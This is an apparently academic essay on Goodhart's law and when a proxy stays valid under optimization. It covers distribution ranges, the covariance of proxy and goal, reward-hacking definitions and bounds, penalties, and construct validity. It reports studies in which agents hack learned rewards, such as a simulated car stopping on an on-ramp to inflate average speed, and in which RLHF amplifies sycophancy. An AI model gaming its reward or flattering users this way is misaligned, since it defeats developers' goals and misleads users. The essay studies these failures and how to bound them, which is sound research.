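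Samplers that trained for 8 million steps mostly supplied clips of good running, while those that trained for 1 million supplied clips of both good and bad running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the rewards from the longer runs therefore fitted good running too closely and gave poor guidance to a beginner that could hardly move. If they are right, the untested states were the ones with low values, as they were for the replacement measure $12 - U$, so leaving the checked range doesn't always mean going to extremes.

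In another experiment, a wall with a narrow gap divided a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent's task was to stay inside. Because the samplers did so, the learned reward had little data about the outside room, and it sometimes gave cells there a higher value than any inside. When a single neural network supplied the reward, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so no one could have told from their performance which reward was safe to reuse.

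These experiments fit the premises well but not perfectly. The frozen reward is a fixed function, as premise 1 requires. But the reward kept changing as new comparisons came in during the sampler's training, so the sampler learned from a series of rewards and never had to learn from scratch on the final one. Its success is therefore partly evidence about the earlier rewards. The failure also isn't universal. In a simpler 10 by 10 grid, longer sampler training did not significantly harm the relearners, even though a direct measure of distance showed the learned reward moving away from the true one after 400,000 steps.

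Later results are also mixed. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed human-written reward and learn a correction to it from preferences. Most of their comparisons are between an agent that optimizes the current reward and a reference agent, so their data include the behavior that the flawed reward encourages. New agents trained from scratch on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose management and pandemic policy. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when training went on for much longer than it had during the repair, so the range over which the repair held depended partly on the amount of optimization. They recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair.

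*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a similar split for reward models frozen after an initial stage of training. A frozen model was good enough where the early data already captured the true reward, but in an environment where the data didn't, the agent hacked the reward and its real performance collapsed.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides comparable evidence for language models. It compared reward models' benchmark scores with their usefulness in two tasks. In the first, a language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In the second, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the language model, and benchmark scores predicted the results only roughly.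 Results were much worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in this training, or came from a different model family than the language model. When the families differed, even top-scoring reward models often brought no improvement. Training takes a language model beyond what it already writes, while picking from 16 answers does not, which may explain why the benchmark predicted the quality of picked answers so much better than the results of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on this benchmark predicted training results much less well than accuracy on prompts similar to those in training.

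Such results could also occur when the reward agrees with the goal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model also needs to give clearly different scores to the answers produced by the particular language model it trains. It proves that which of two reward models trains better can depend on the starting policy, even when all the starting policies are equally good by the true reward. A reward that fails to train a new agent may therefore be accurate but give nearly the same score to everything that agent happens to do.

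### When acting on a proxy changes more than the distribution

Premises 1 and 4 are more convincing when a ministry picks among existing schools than when somebody intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant write that a regulator who intervenes "changes the state-space", which seems to directly contradict premise 4.

Suppose that good teaching $X$ raises both test scores and learning, so that

$$M = X + e_1, \qquad G = X + e_2,$$

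where $X$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the ministry finds a school with a score of 4, it should expect learning of 2, because half the variation in scores comes from teaching. But if a clerk picks a school at random and changes its score to 4, the ministry should expect learning of 0. The score is the same in both cases, but what it implies about learning depends on how it came about.

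A defender of the range thesis can answer that a state is a full description of a situation, including whether anybody altered the scores. If $U(s)$ is the recorded score, it is still a fixed function of the state, and the clerk has only made states with altered scores more common. The same answer works for Manheim and Garrabrant's example of windmills that slow the wind enough to make the model used to place them inaccurate, because the state should have included the windmills.

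This answer preserves the premises, but it means that no check made before anyone relies on the scores can sample the states that matter, because nobody yet has a reason to alter the scores. The Army Air Forces could widen their checked range because the men they would have rejected already existed, but a ministry can't visit schools that have responded to a bonus until it offers one. It could try the bonus in a few districts first, but that is already a small-scale use of the proxy, and teachers might respond differently to a temporary trial.

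*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) examined an artificial case of this kind. The researchers used a search procedure to choose a reward for agents with simulated internal needs. They then trained new agents on that reward, with an added action that reset those needs for free. The search couldn't have guarded against this action because the action didn't exist at the time, and as the title indicates, the shortcut broke the reward. In an earlier study with a reward the researchers had designed by hand, their agents learned to use an easy reset and stopped solving the task, even though solving it would have earned more of that reward. That failure involved more than a mismatch between proxy and goal, since the agents weren't maximizing the proxy either.

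People can react to a proxy as well. *Performative Prediction* (2020) uses the word "performative" for predictions that change the outcomes they concern. In an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a lender charges higher interest to people whom a model predicts are likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a certain kind of borrower defaults 10 percent of the time on a low-interest loan and 20 percent of the time on a high-interest one. If the lender offers the low-interest loan when the model predicts 10 percent and the high-interest loan when it predicts 20 percent, either prediction will turn out to be right, although they contradict each other.

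So the distribution can depend on the proxy itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a "distribution map", $D(\theta)$, which takes a model's parameters $\theta$ and gives the distribution of data that emerges after people start using the model. The lender needs a model that is valid over its own $D(\theta)$, but historical data come from some other distribution. Retraining on new data may not solve the problem, because the retrained model shifts the distribution again, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out.

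The defender can put the reaction into the state here too. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) discusses a method that does almost this. The method treats the prediction as an input alongside the borrower's income and other features, and learns how the outcome depends on all of them. That relationship can stay fixed while a new model changes which combinations of features and predictions occur. But the method assumes that predictions affect the outcome and not the features. It also needs past cases in which similar borrowers received different predictions, because without them the data can't show what would have happened under a different prediction.

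Reactions are harder to absorb when they change the goal. *Performative Prediction* mentions recommendations that shape people's preferences. Suppose a video service wants to show people what they like, but its recommendations change what they like. We can keep $V$ fixed by including people's current tastes in the state and having $V$ measure how well the service satisfies them. But then the service could succeed by giving people tastes that are easy to satisfy. The same service may be failing if $V$ instead measures satisfaction of their original tastes. We can't determine which of these functions is the goal by describing the state in more detail.

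The thesis also risks becoming true by definition. If a defender may add a detail to the state whenever the relationship between proxy and goal seems to change, no observation could count against premise 4. Testing the premise requires fixing the description of the state in advance. A ministry might list pupils' prior knowledge, the lessons they had and their hours of exam practice. Premise 4 then predicts that schools alike in these respects will show the same relationship between scores and learning before and after the bonus. If teachers start altering marks, the prediction will be wrong. The defender can add altered marks to the list afterwards, but a ministry that relied on the original list will have been misled.

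### A weak form and a strong form

How much these problems matter depends on what the thesis is supposed to show. In its weak form, the thesis is that a check guarantees nothing outside its range without further assumptions. This needs only premise 2 and the fact that two functions can agree on every state in a sample and differ on the next one, so it doesn't depend on premise 4. If acting on a proxy changes how it relates to the goal, an earlier check guarantees even less.

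The weak form allows extrapolation if something supports it. In the table's example, suppose we know that the gap between score and learning never changes by more than 2 points from one hour of practice to the next. A checker who found no gap at 5 hours can then conclude that it is at most 4 points at 7 hours and at most 10 points at 10 hours. The true gaps are 2 and 8 points. The sample from 0 to 5 hours can't justify the 2-point limit, because the gap there is always zero, so the support has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of what causes the scores.

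The strong form of the thesis is that there is no fact about a proxy's validity beyond what somebody has checked. The four premises don't support this, and premise 1 conflicts with it. If score and learning are functions of the state, then at 8 hours of practice the score is 8 and learning is 4, whether or not anyone has visited such a class. To reach the strong form, we would have to replace premise 3 with the claim that calling a proxy valid describes only the states in the sample. Then nobody could be wrong about an unchecked state, and it would make no sense to say that an airport relied on its wind gauge in a storm the gauge couldn't handle.

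The strong form would also undermine the idea that the two failures are one. Two inspectors can be describing the same failure only if both reports are about how scores relate to learning across all possible schools. If there are no facts about schools that nobody has visited, the inspectors just have two samples with different results.

Someone might defend the strong form for certain goals by denying that the goal has a value in every state. People may have no settled preferences about situations nobody has imagined, and in those situations a proxy for their preferences would have nothing to match or fail to match. This is plausible for some goals but not for most of the examples so far, since a rejected cadet, for instance, would either have learned to fly or not. Even where it is plausible, the reason is that the goal is unsettled, and more checking would not change that.

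The range thesis lies between these forms. The claim that validity is relative to a distribution needs premises 1 and 3, and it allows for facts about distributions that nobody has sampled. The further claim that the two inspectors saw one failure also needs premise 4. This further claim is well supported when optimization selects among states that already existed. But when a bonus leads teachers to do things that no earlier description of a school included, the inspector who says that the test worked until the ministry rewarded it may be reporting a real change. A defender of the thesis can then call it the same failure only by redescribing the schools after the fact.

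## Judging a proxy from the point where optimization starts

Someone can accept that a proxy is valid only relative to a distribution and still deny that the two inspectors saw the same failure. Whether a little pressure on scores would have raised average learning depends on the distribution of schools before the ministry offered its bonus, and on how scores relate to learning within that distribution. It doesn't depend on which schools an inspector visited. On this view, "it worked until we optimized it" and "it never worked" are claims about the same starting distribution, and they can't both be true.

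### The effect of a little pressure

To make this precise, suppose that optimization reweights states exponentially. If $p_0(s)$ is the starting probability of state $s$, its probability under pressure $b$ is

$$p_b(s) = \frac{p_0(s)\,e^{bU(s)}}{Z(b)}, \qquad Z(b) = \sum_s p_0(s)\,e^{bU(s)}.$$

At $b = 0$ we have the starting distribution. At $b = 0.2$, every extra point on the proxy multiplies a state's weight by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. The average goal is

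$$E_b[V] = \frac{\sum_s p_0(s)\,e^{bU(s)}\,V(s)}{Z(b)}.$$

Differentiating by $b$ puts an extra factor of $U(s)$ in every term of the numerator and every term of $Z(b)$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{db}E_b[V] = E_b[UV] - E_b[U]\,E_b[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_b(U,V).$$

At any level of pressure, the average goal changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and goal at that level. At $b = 0$, this is the covariance in the starting distribution. If it is positive, the first bit of pressure raises the average goal, and if it is negative, the first bit lowers it. If it is zero, the average starts out level before rising or falling.

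If we put $U$ in place of $V$ in the same formula, we find that the average proxy rises at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative. So the proxy improves whether or not the goal does. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves matching results for a student language model that learns to imitate a teacher model. With a small training step, the student's choice of next word moves closer to the teacher's at a rate equal to the variance of the training signal, while its expected reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of that signal with the reward. When this covariance is negative, the student becomes more like its teacher and worse at the task.

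Exponential reweighting arises when developers train a language model to maximize a learned reward minus a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the starting model, as they often do. The ideal solution to that problem is the starting distribution reweighted exponentially by the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this fact to study why models often agree more with users' false beliefs after such training. Under light optimization, agreement becomes more common if, among the starting model's answers, the reward model scores agreeing ones higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how mixed the starting model's answers are, so a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs changes little. In the paper's experiments, such gaps in reward were common and predicted the direction in which behavior changed.

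The classes the three checkers disagreed about show how much the starting point matters. In these classes, the score $U$ equals the hours of practice, $x$. Learning, $V$, also equals $x$ up to 6 hours, but equals $12 - x$ beyond that. Suppose every class in the starting range is equally common.

| Hours of practice at the start | Covariance at the start | Average learning, $b = 0$ | $b = 0.2$ | $b = 0.5$ | Limit as $b$ grows |
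|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 2.92 | 2.50 | 3.07 | 3.77 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 2.73 | 3.18 | 3.45 | 3.15 | 2 |
| 2 to 10 | 0 | 3.78 | 3.64 | 3.17 | 2 |
| 7 to 10 | −1.25 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 2.92 | 2 |

When optimization starts from all eleven classes, average learning rises until $b$ is about 0.2, where the covariance has dropped almost to zero. The gain is gone by about $b = 0.48$, and under extreme pressure only the class with 10 hours of practice affects the average, and learning there is 2. When optimization starts from the classes with 7 to 10 hours, average learning falls immediately.

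This doesn't depend much on the form of selection. Shapira and colleagues also study picking the highest-reward answer out of $N$ random answers. With $N = 2$, the average of any quantity changes by twice its covariance with the proxy's rank, where rank means the share of states that score no higher. In the example with eleven classes, picking the higher-scoring of two random classes raises average learning from 3.18 to 3.68. Picking the highest-scoring of four gives 3.42, and of eight gives 2.76.

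The second inspector visited schools that already drilled their pupils, and so measured the covariance at some later value of $b$. That measurement may be accurate, but "never" also covers the schools as they were at $b = 0$, where the inspector has no data. If the covariance was positive there, "never" is false and the first inspector is right about the test's history.

### A proxy that was never a proxy

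Laidlaw and colleagues build the starting point into their definition of a proxy by requiring it to correlate positively with the true reward under the base policy. They do this partly to exclude cases such as an agent trained on the true reward multiplied by $-1$. Optimization then makes the true reward fall, as it does when an agent exploits a flawed reward, but they don't want to call this reward hacking because the negated reward was never a reasonable stand-in for the true one. Its correlation with the true reward is $-1$ under any base policy for which the true reward varies.

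They then define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. They call a proxy "hackable" if a policy that is optimal for it gets less true reward than the base policy.

These definitions distinguish between the inspectors' complaints. In the example, the score is a proxy when classes start at 0 to 10 hours, and it is hackable because full optimization lowers average learning from 3.18 to 2. When classes start at 7 to 10 hours, the score isn't a proxy, so the fall in learning isn't hacking. The definitions are less helpful between $b = 0.2$ and $b = 0.48$, where more pressure already reduces learning. Many people would say that the score has stopped working, but average learning is still above where it began, so Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call it hacking.

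### How much optimization a starting correlation can support

A positive covariance at the start only guarantees a gain for some small amount of pressure, which could be tiny. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a result that covers larger amounts. Let $D$ be the starting distribution and $D'$ the distribution after optimization. For an agent that acts over time, these record how much of its time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Let $r$ be the correlation of proxy and goal over $D$. Let $p$ be the rise in the average proxy from $D$ to $D'$ and $g$ the rise in the average goal, each measured in standard deviations over $D$. Their Theorem 5.1 says that

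$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(p - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_s \frac{\big(D'(s)-D(s)\big)^2}{D(s)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the distribution has moved. It is zero if nothing changed, and it grows quickly when states that used to be rare become common.

To prove the theorem, we put the proxy and goal in standard units and consider the proxy minus $r$ times the goal. This difference has variance $1 - r^2$ over $D$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $D$ to $D'$ changes the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance over $D$ and $\chi^2$. So $p - rg$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, and solving for $g$ gives the theorem.

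The theorem applies only if every state that occurs in $D'$ also occurs in $D$. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve the bound under the same condition. They ask which goal, out of all those that have correlation $r$ with the proxy over $D$, would do worst under $D'$. Their answer gives

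$$g \;\ge\; rp - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

This comes from splitting the goal into $r$ times the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Raising the proxy's average by $p$ raises the average of the first part by $rp$ and takes up $p^2$ of the divergence. The remainder might fall, but only $\chi^2 - p^2$ of the divergence is left to lower it.

Suppose that the correlation is 0.9 and that optimization raises the average proxy by one standard deviation.

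| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in the goal, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed change in the goal, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 5.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.42 | −0.41 |

The newer bound is much better when the distribution has moved no further than it had to, but the advantage soon shrinks as it moves further. When the proxy has risen, both bounds are positive exactly when $p^2 > (1-r^2)\,\chi^2$. The newer bound can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but only in cases where the older one already guarantees some improvement.

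We can test both bounds on the eleven classes, where the starting correlation is 0.49. At $b = 0.2$, the first bound guarantees that average learning rises by at least 0.20 points, and the second guarantees at least 0.26. The actual rise is 0.27. At $b = 0.5$, both bounds allow a fall of up to 0.11 points, and the actual fall is 0.03.

Someone who knows the starting correlation between the proxy and the goal, and can measure how far the distribution and the proxy have moved, can sometimes conclude that the goal has risen without observing the goal again. The weak form of the range thesis allows this because the condition on which states may occur is the further assumption it requires. That condition fails if all the classes practiced for 5 hours or less at the start and a bonus pushes them up to 8 hours, however strong the starting correlation was.

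A failure to certify improvement is also weak evidence of harm. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where their bound is not above zero for any allowed policy, even though some policy improves both proxy and goal using only states and actions from the base policy's own range. The bound of Liu and colleagues becomes positive at the same threshold, so it can't certify those policies either.

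### What a penalty for moving away did in practice

The theorem suggests training by maximizing the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this penalty and others in five environments. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs with the penalty that did best in each environment.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
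|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Watering tomatoes on a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few cars among many human drivers. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the agent's car stops on a highway on-ramp and stays there. Highway traffic then flows freely, which raises average speed, but the drivers stuck on the ramp never arrive. Human drivers rarely do this, so such states barely affected the correlation under the base policy. With the best penalty, optimizing the same proxy cut the loss to roughly half the base policy's.

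The glucose experiment shows why the choice of distribution to penalize matters. An agent gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and its proxy reward includes the cost of the insulin. Developers of language models usually penalize changes in the model's actions in a given situation. But if the agent gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions hardly change, while the patients' glucose levels can drift far outside the healthy range. The best penalty on actions left the true reward at −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy. Penalizing changes in how often each state and action occurs raised it to −47.6 thousand. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general. For a language model that writes one answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because its actions don't affect which prompt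 comes next.

The gain for the language model was small, and the "true reward" in that experiment is another reward model. A separate AI judge preferred the penalized model's answers to the base model's about 53 percent of the time. With the more usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, the median was 51.5 percent, and one of the five runs reached only 12 percent.

A developer would probably get worse results than these in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. In traffic control, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty. Nobody can calculate the divergence exactly in these environments, so the method trains a second network to estimate it. Liu and colleagues found that the original experiments gave that network too little training, and the resulting policies still spent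 some time in states that the reference policy never reaches, where the theorem doesn't apply. Training the network for longer considerably reduced that time.

The experiments are good evidence that a proxy with a positive correlation at the start can be useful close to the start and disastrous far from it. All five proxies had that correlation, so the experiments don't compare them with rewards that lack it, and we have only the mathematics for that comparison.

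### A good start can lead anywhere

We can't predict what happens under heavy optimization pressure from the covariance at the start. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect as pressure grows. Whether this happens depends largely on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the goal plus a gap, $M = G + \xi$, and examine the cases where $M$ exceeds some cutoff $m$ as $m$ grows without limit. They drop the assumption, made earlier in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the gap is independent of the goal.

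First they let the goal and the gap follow a joint normal distribution, which has light tails. Write $a$ for the variance of the goal, $v$ for the variance of the gap and $c$ for their covariance, with $a$ larger than $v$. For large $m$,

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+v+2c}\,m.$$

The average value of the goal therefore grows without limit. But the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, an extreme case of range restriction. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern "benign". An inspector looking only at the selected cases would find almost no relationship and might well report that the proxy had stopped working, even though stricter selection would still improve the goal.

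When $G$ and $M$ are jointly normal, their covariance before selection, the numerator $a + c$, determines how the average of $G$ responds throughout optimization. Exponential reweighting shifts the means of a normal distribution but doesn't change its variances or covariances, so the average of $G$ keeps rising at the same rate however large $b$ becomes.

Their second model gives the gap a heavy tail. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and large gaps occur mostly where the goal is small. With one choice of parameters, the chance that the gap exceeds $x$ is

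$$P(\xi > x \mid G) = e^{-G(x^3-1)} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1.$$

This chance, averaged over all values of the goal, is $1/x^3$. The proxy tracks the goal fairly well at the start, with a correlation of 0.65. The heavy tail makes $Z(b)$ infinite for every $b$ above zero, so we can't use exponential reweighting, but we can still select with a cutoff.

| Cases kept | Share of all cases | Average goal |
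|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.00 |
| Proxy above 2 | 67% | 1.29 |
| Proxy above 5 | 2.8% | 3.50 |
| Proxy above 10 | 0.11% | 1.13 |
| Proxy above 20 | 0.0125% | 0.001 |

Most proxy values above 5 occur because the goal is high. But very high goals become rare much faster than very large gaps do, so almost every proxy value above 20 is due to a large gap, and in this model a large gap comes with a tiny goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises, which they call the "strong" form of Goodhart's law. The damage would be milder if the gap had the same tail but were independent of the goal. Extreme proxy values would then carry almost no information about the goal, and its average would return to about 1.

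Somebody who kept the top 3 percent of cases and saw the average goal more than triple would have good reason to select harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses results of this kind to argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a fixed limit on optimization. The starting correlation doesn't locate that point, but the bounds above give developers a distance from the start within which the average goal cannot have fallen. This is weaker than knowing the breaking point, but it may be enough. To use it, developers need to know the correlation, measure the divergence and make sure the system stays within states that already occurred.

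### Which starting point?

A defender of the range thesis can object that this reply only changes what validity is relative to. Even if validity doesn't depend on the checker, it depends on the starting distribution, which somebody has to choose. In the table of classes, the covariance is positive if we start at 0 hours of practice and exactly zero if we start at 2. So whether the score "ever worked" depends on whether we count the classes that hardly practice.

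Neth has an example in which the start reverses the verdict on full optimization as well. Suppose we care about two things, $x$ and $y$, which might be happiness and beauty. The goal is $x + y$, but we can measure only $x$, so that is the proxy. Neither quantity can be negative, and resources are limited:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Maximizing the proxy means putting everything into $x$, which gives $y = 0$ and $x = \log_2 19 \approx 4.25$, so the goal ends at about 4.25. The goal has fallen from 6 if the world started at $(3,3)$, but risen from 4 if it started at $(2,2)$, even though the proxy, the goal, the constraint and the final state are the same in both cases.

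Whether the goal rises at first also depends on the route the optimizer takes. If it leaves $y$ unchanged for as long as the constraint allows, then from $(3,3)$ the goal rises to 6.58 before falling to 4.25, and from $(2,2)$ it rises to 6 before also falling to 4.25. An optimizer that cuts $y$ immediately could make the goal fall from the start, and Neth assumes nothing about the route. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises the goal in some neighborhood of the starting state.

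We can avoid choosing a starting point by comparing the final state with the best possible one. In Neth's example, the goal is highest when $x$ and $y$ are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64, so maximizing the proxy loses 2.4 wherever the world began. Neth calls this the ideal proxy loss, as opposed to the actual proxy loss, which is measured from the status quo and is 1.75 from $(3,3)$ and $-0.25$ from $(2,2)$. The ideal loss measures how much better things could have been, which is positive for nearly every proxy, but it doesn't measure whether using the proxy was better than leaving things alone. Calculating it also requires knowing the best possible state, in which case a proxy is rarely needed.

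The objection is right that the verdict depends on the start, but that doesn't make it depend on who is checking. If two inspectors agree on the start but disagree on the sign of the covariance, one of them has made a mistake, and they can settle the matter by drawing a larger sample from the start. The objection would succeed only if the choice of start were arbitrary, and often it isn't.

When somebody has to decide whether to use a proxy, the starting point is the current situation. A ministry considering a bonus needs to compare schools with the bonus to the same schools without it. It can check records of how much those schools' classes practice now, and if some practice for less than 2 hours a week, they belong in the starting distribution. Neth also measures harm from the status quo, using a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that something the proxy leaves out is above its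 minimum now, and that every possible state in which that thing is at its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The condition holds at $(3,3)$ but not at $(2,2)$.

By the same reasoning, different decisions can have different starting points. Five years later, the ministry might ask whether to increase the bonus. The starting point for that decision is the schools as they are after five years of the bonus. If average learning has already passed its peak, the covariance in those schools is negative and more pressure will do harm. The second inspector's figures are the right ones for this decision, but they don't show that introducing the bonus was a mistake, because that decision had a different starting point.

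In AI training, the starting point can be even more definite, because a language model begins reward training with a particular set of weights, which determine its distribution of answers to any given set of prompts. Often the reward model was trained on answers from that same language model, so the starting distribution and the checked range coincide by design. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this helps by proving that if a learned reward's mean squared error over the starting model's behavior is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For example, an error of one fifth of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8 at the start.

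Their other base policies vary in how natural they are. For traffic control, they used a standard model of human driving, which describes what would happen on the road without the agent. For pandemic policy, they mixed strategies that governments had used with others written by hand, and a different mixture would have given a somewhat different correlation and a different threshold for hacking. On the tomato grid, they trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random a tenth of the time to leave room for improvement. This is a reasonable setup, but the task gives no particular reason to choose one tenth.

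Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that when people write a reward by hand, they usually "imagine a distribution of behavior" and choose a reward that fits the goal there. If we treat that imagined distribution as the starting point, the objection regains much of its force, because two designers could imagine different drivers, and only one might think of cars that stop on the ramp. The verdict on the proxy would then depend on what the designer had in mind, which is close to depending on what the designer had checked. It seems better to treat the imagined distribution as the designer's guess about the real one. A designer who pictured ordinary traffic on a road where drivers already block the ramps was wrong about the starting point, and counting the cars would show this.

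A proxy is hardest to judge from its starting point when people have always acted on it. If developers retrain a reward model every few weeks, each new starting point is the product of earlier optimization. Schools may have drilled their pupils for an examination since the year it was introduced. We could still ask how scores would relate to learning in schools that had never heard of the exam, but such schools may never have existed. In that case, "it worked until we optimized it" doesn't refer to any actual starting distribution.

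## When the standard used in the check is itself wrong

Two inspectors who disagree about the covariance at the start can settle the matter with a larger sample only if they can observe learning, which nobody can do directly. In practice, an inspector compares test scores with a stand-in for learning, such as a longer examination or teachers' ratings. Psychologists call this stand-in the criterion, and it is usually another proxy.

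Many of the checks described so far relied on a criterion that stood in for the goal. The Army Air Forces wanted good pilots, but they checked test scores against graduation from pilot training. Laidlaw and colleagues scored their language model with a second reward model. If a criterion differs from the goal, a proxy can match the criterion perfectly and still be a bad guide to the goal.

### Perfect agreement with the wrong standard

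Suppose the ministry in a country with only five schools wants to know how much pupils learn at school, and checks a short test against a three-hour examination on the same material. Suppose also, in the spirit of Popham's complaint, that each mark is the sum of what a pupil learned at school and what they picked up at home.

| School | Short test (proxy) | Long examination (criterion) | Learned at school (goal) |
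|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 40 |

An inspector who visits schools A and B finds that the test and the examination agree exactly. Visiting all five schools gives the same result, with a correlation of 1 and every pair of schools in the same order. But the correlation between the test and what pupils learned at school is zero, and school C, which teaches the most, comes third on the test. The test puts four pairs of schools in the right order and four in the wrong order, and the schools in the other two pairs taught equally well.

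The inspector has already checked every state, so they cannot widen the range. They would need information about the last column to discover the problem.

Most real criteria track the goal to some extent. Call the criterion $W$, and measure $U$, $V$ and $W$ in units that give each an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $a$ be the correlation of the proxy with the criterion, and $b$ the correlation of the criterion with the goal. Then

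$$U = aW + e_1, \qquad V = bW + e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the parts of the proxy and the goal that the criterion doesn't predict. Their standard deviations are $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-b^2}$, and they can be related to each other in any way. The correlation of the proxy with the goal can therefore be anything in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

Suppose a check finds $a = 0.8$, better than the 0.64 that the pilot stanine achieved, and suppose $b = 0.6$. The range is then $0.48 \pm 0.48$, so the proxy could be anywhere from useless to almost perfect. A larger sample gives a more precise value of $a$ but no information about $b$, because it contains no observations of the goal.

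### Three forms of construct error

To define construct error exactly, we fix the starting distribution $D_0$ and one of the earlier definitions of agreement. Someone who uses $U$ as a proxy for $V$ makes a construct error if $U$ does not agree with $V$ over $D_0$, even after averaging out random noise. The noise condition excludes tests that are merely unreliable. If pupils guess some answers, the ministry can give several versions of the test and average the marks, but averaging does not remove the effect of pupils' homes shown in the table above.

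The definition of a construct error doesn't mention a criterion, so a proxy can pass every check against its criterion and still have a construct error. The definition also doesn't cover a proxy that measures something other than the goal if the two happen to match throughout the starting distribution, but people who think validity depends on what causes a reading would call that proxy invalid too.

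A proxy may measure the wrong attribute. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) mentions studies that measured a judge's empathy by how well the judge predicted someone's questionnaire answers after briefly observing that person. A mathematical analysis of the scoring showed that the results depended on several traits that affect how a judge perceives anybody, so the scores were no evidence of a talent for reading particular people.

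A proxy may also capture only part of the attribute. Researchers can measure an animal's hunger by the time since its last meal, but if they think of hunger as a need in the body's tissues, this measure leaves out how much energy the animal has used. If two rats eat at noon and one spends the afternoon running on a wheel, they are not equally hungry at six. Whether the omission causes a construct error depends on the starting distribution. If all the rats are equally inactive, time since feeding may rank their hunger correctly.

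In other cases the goal is too vague for there to be a fact about whether the proxy agrees with it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two researchers, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it doesn't. Each of them has a definite goal. But if a researcher has never chosen between the two meanings, there are two candidate goals, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and the test may agree with only one of them. It is then neither true nor false that the test agrees with "the goal".

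The ministry could be in this position without knowing it. The short test in the table measures "learning" perfectly if the word includes what children pick up at home, but it is useless for comparing schools if the word means only what the school taught. A new test wouldn't fix the problem, because the instructions are as much at fault as the test.

### Validating a test without a good criterion

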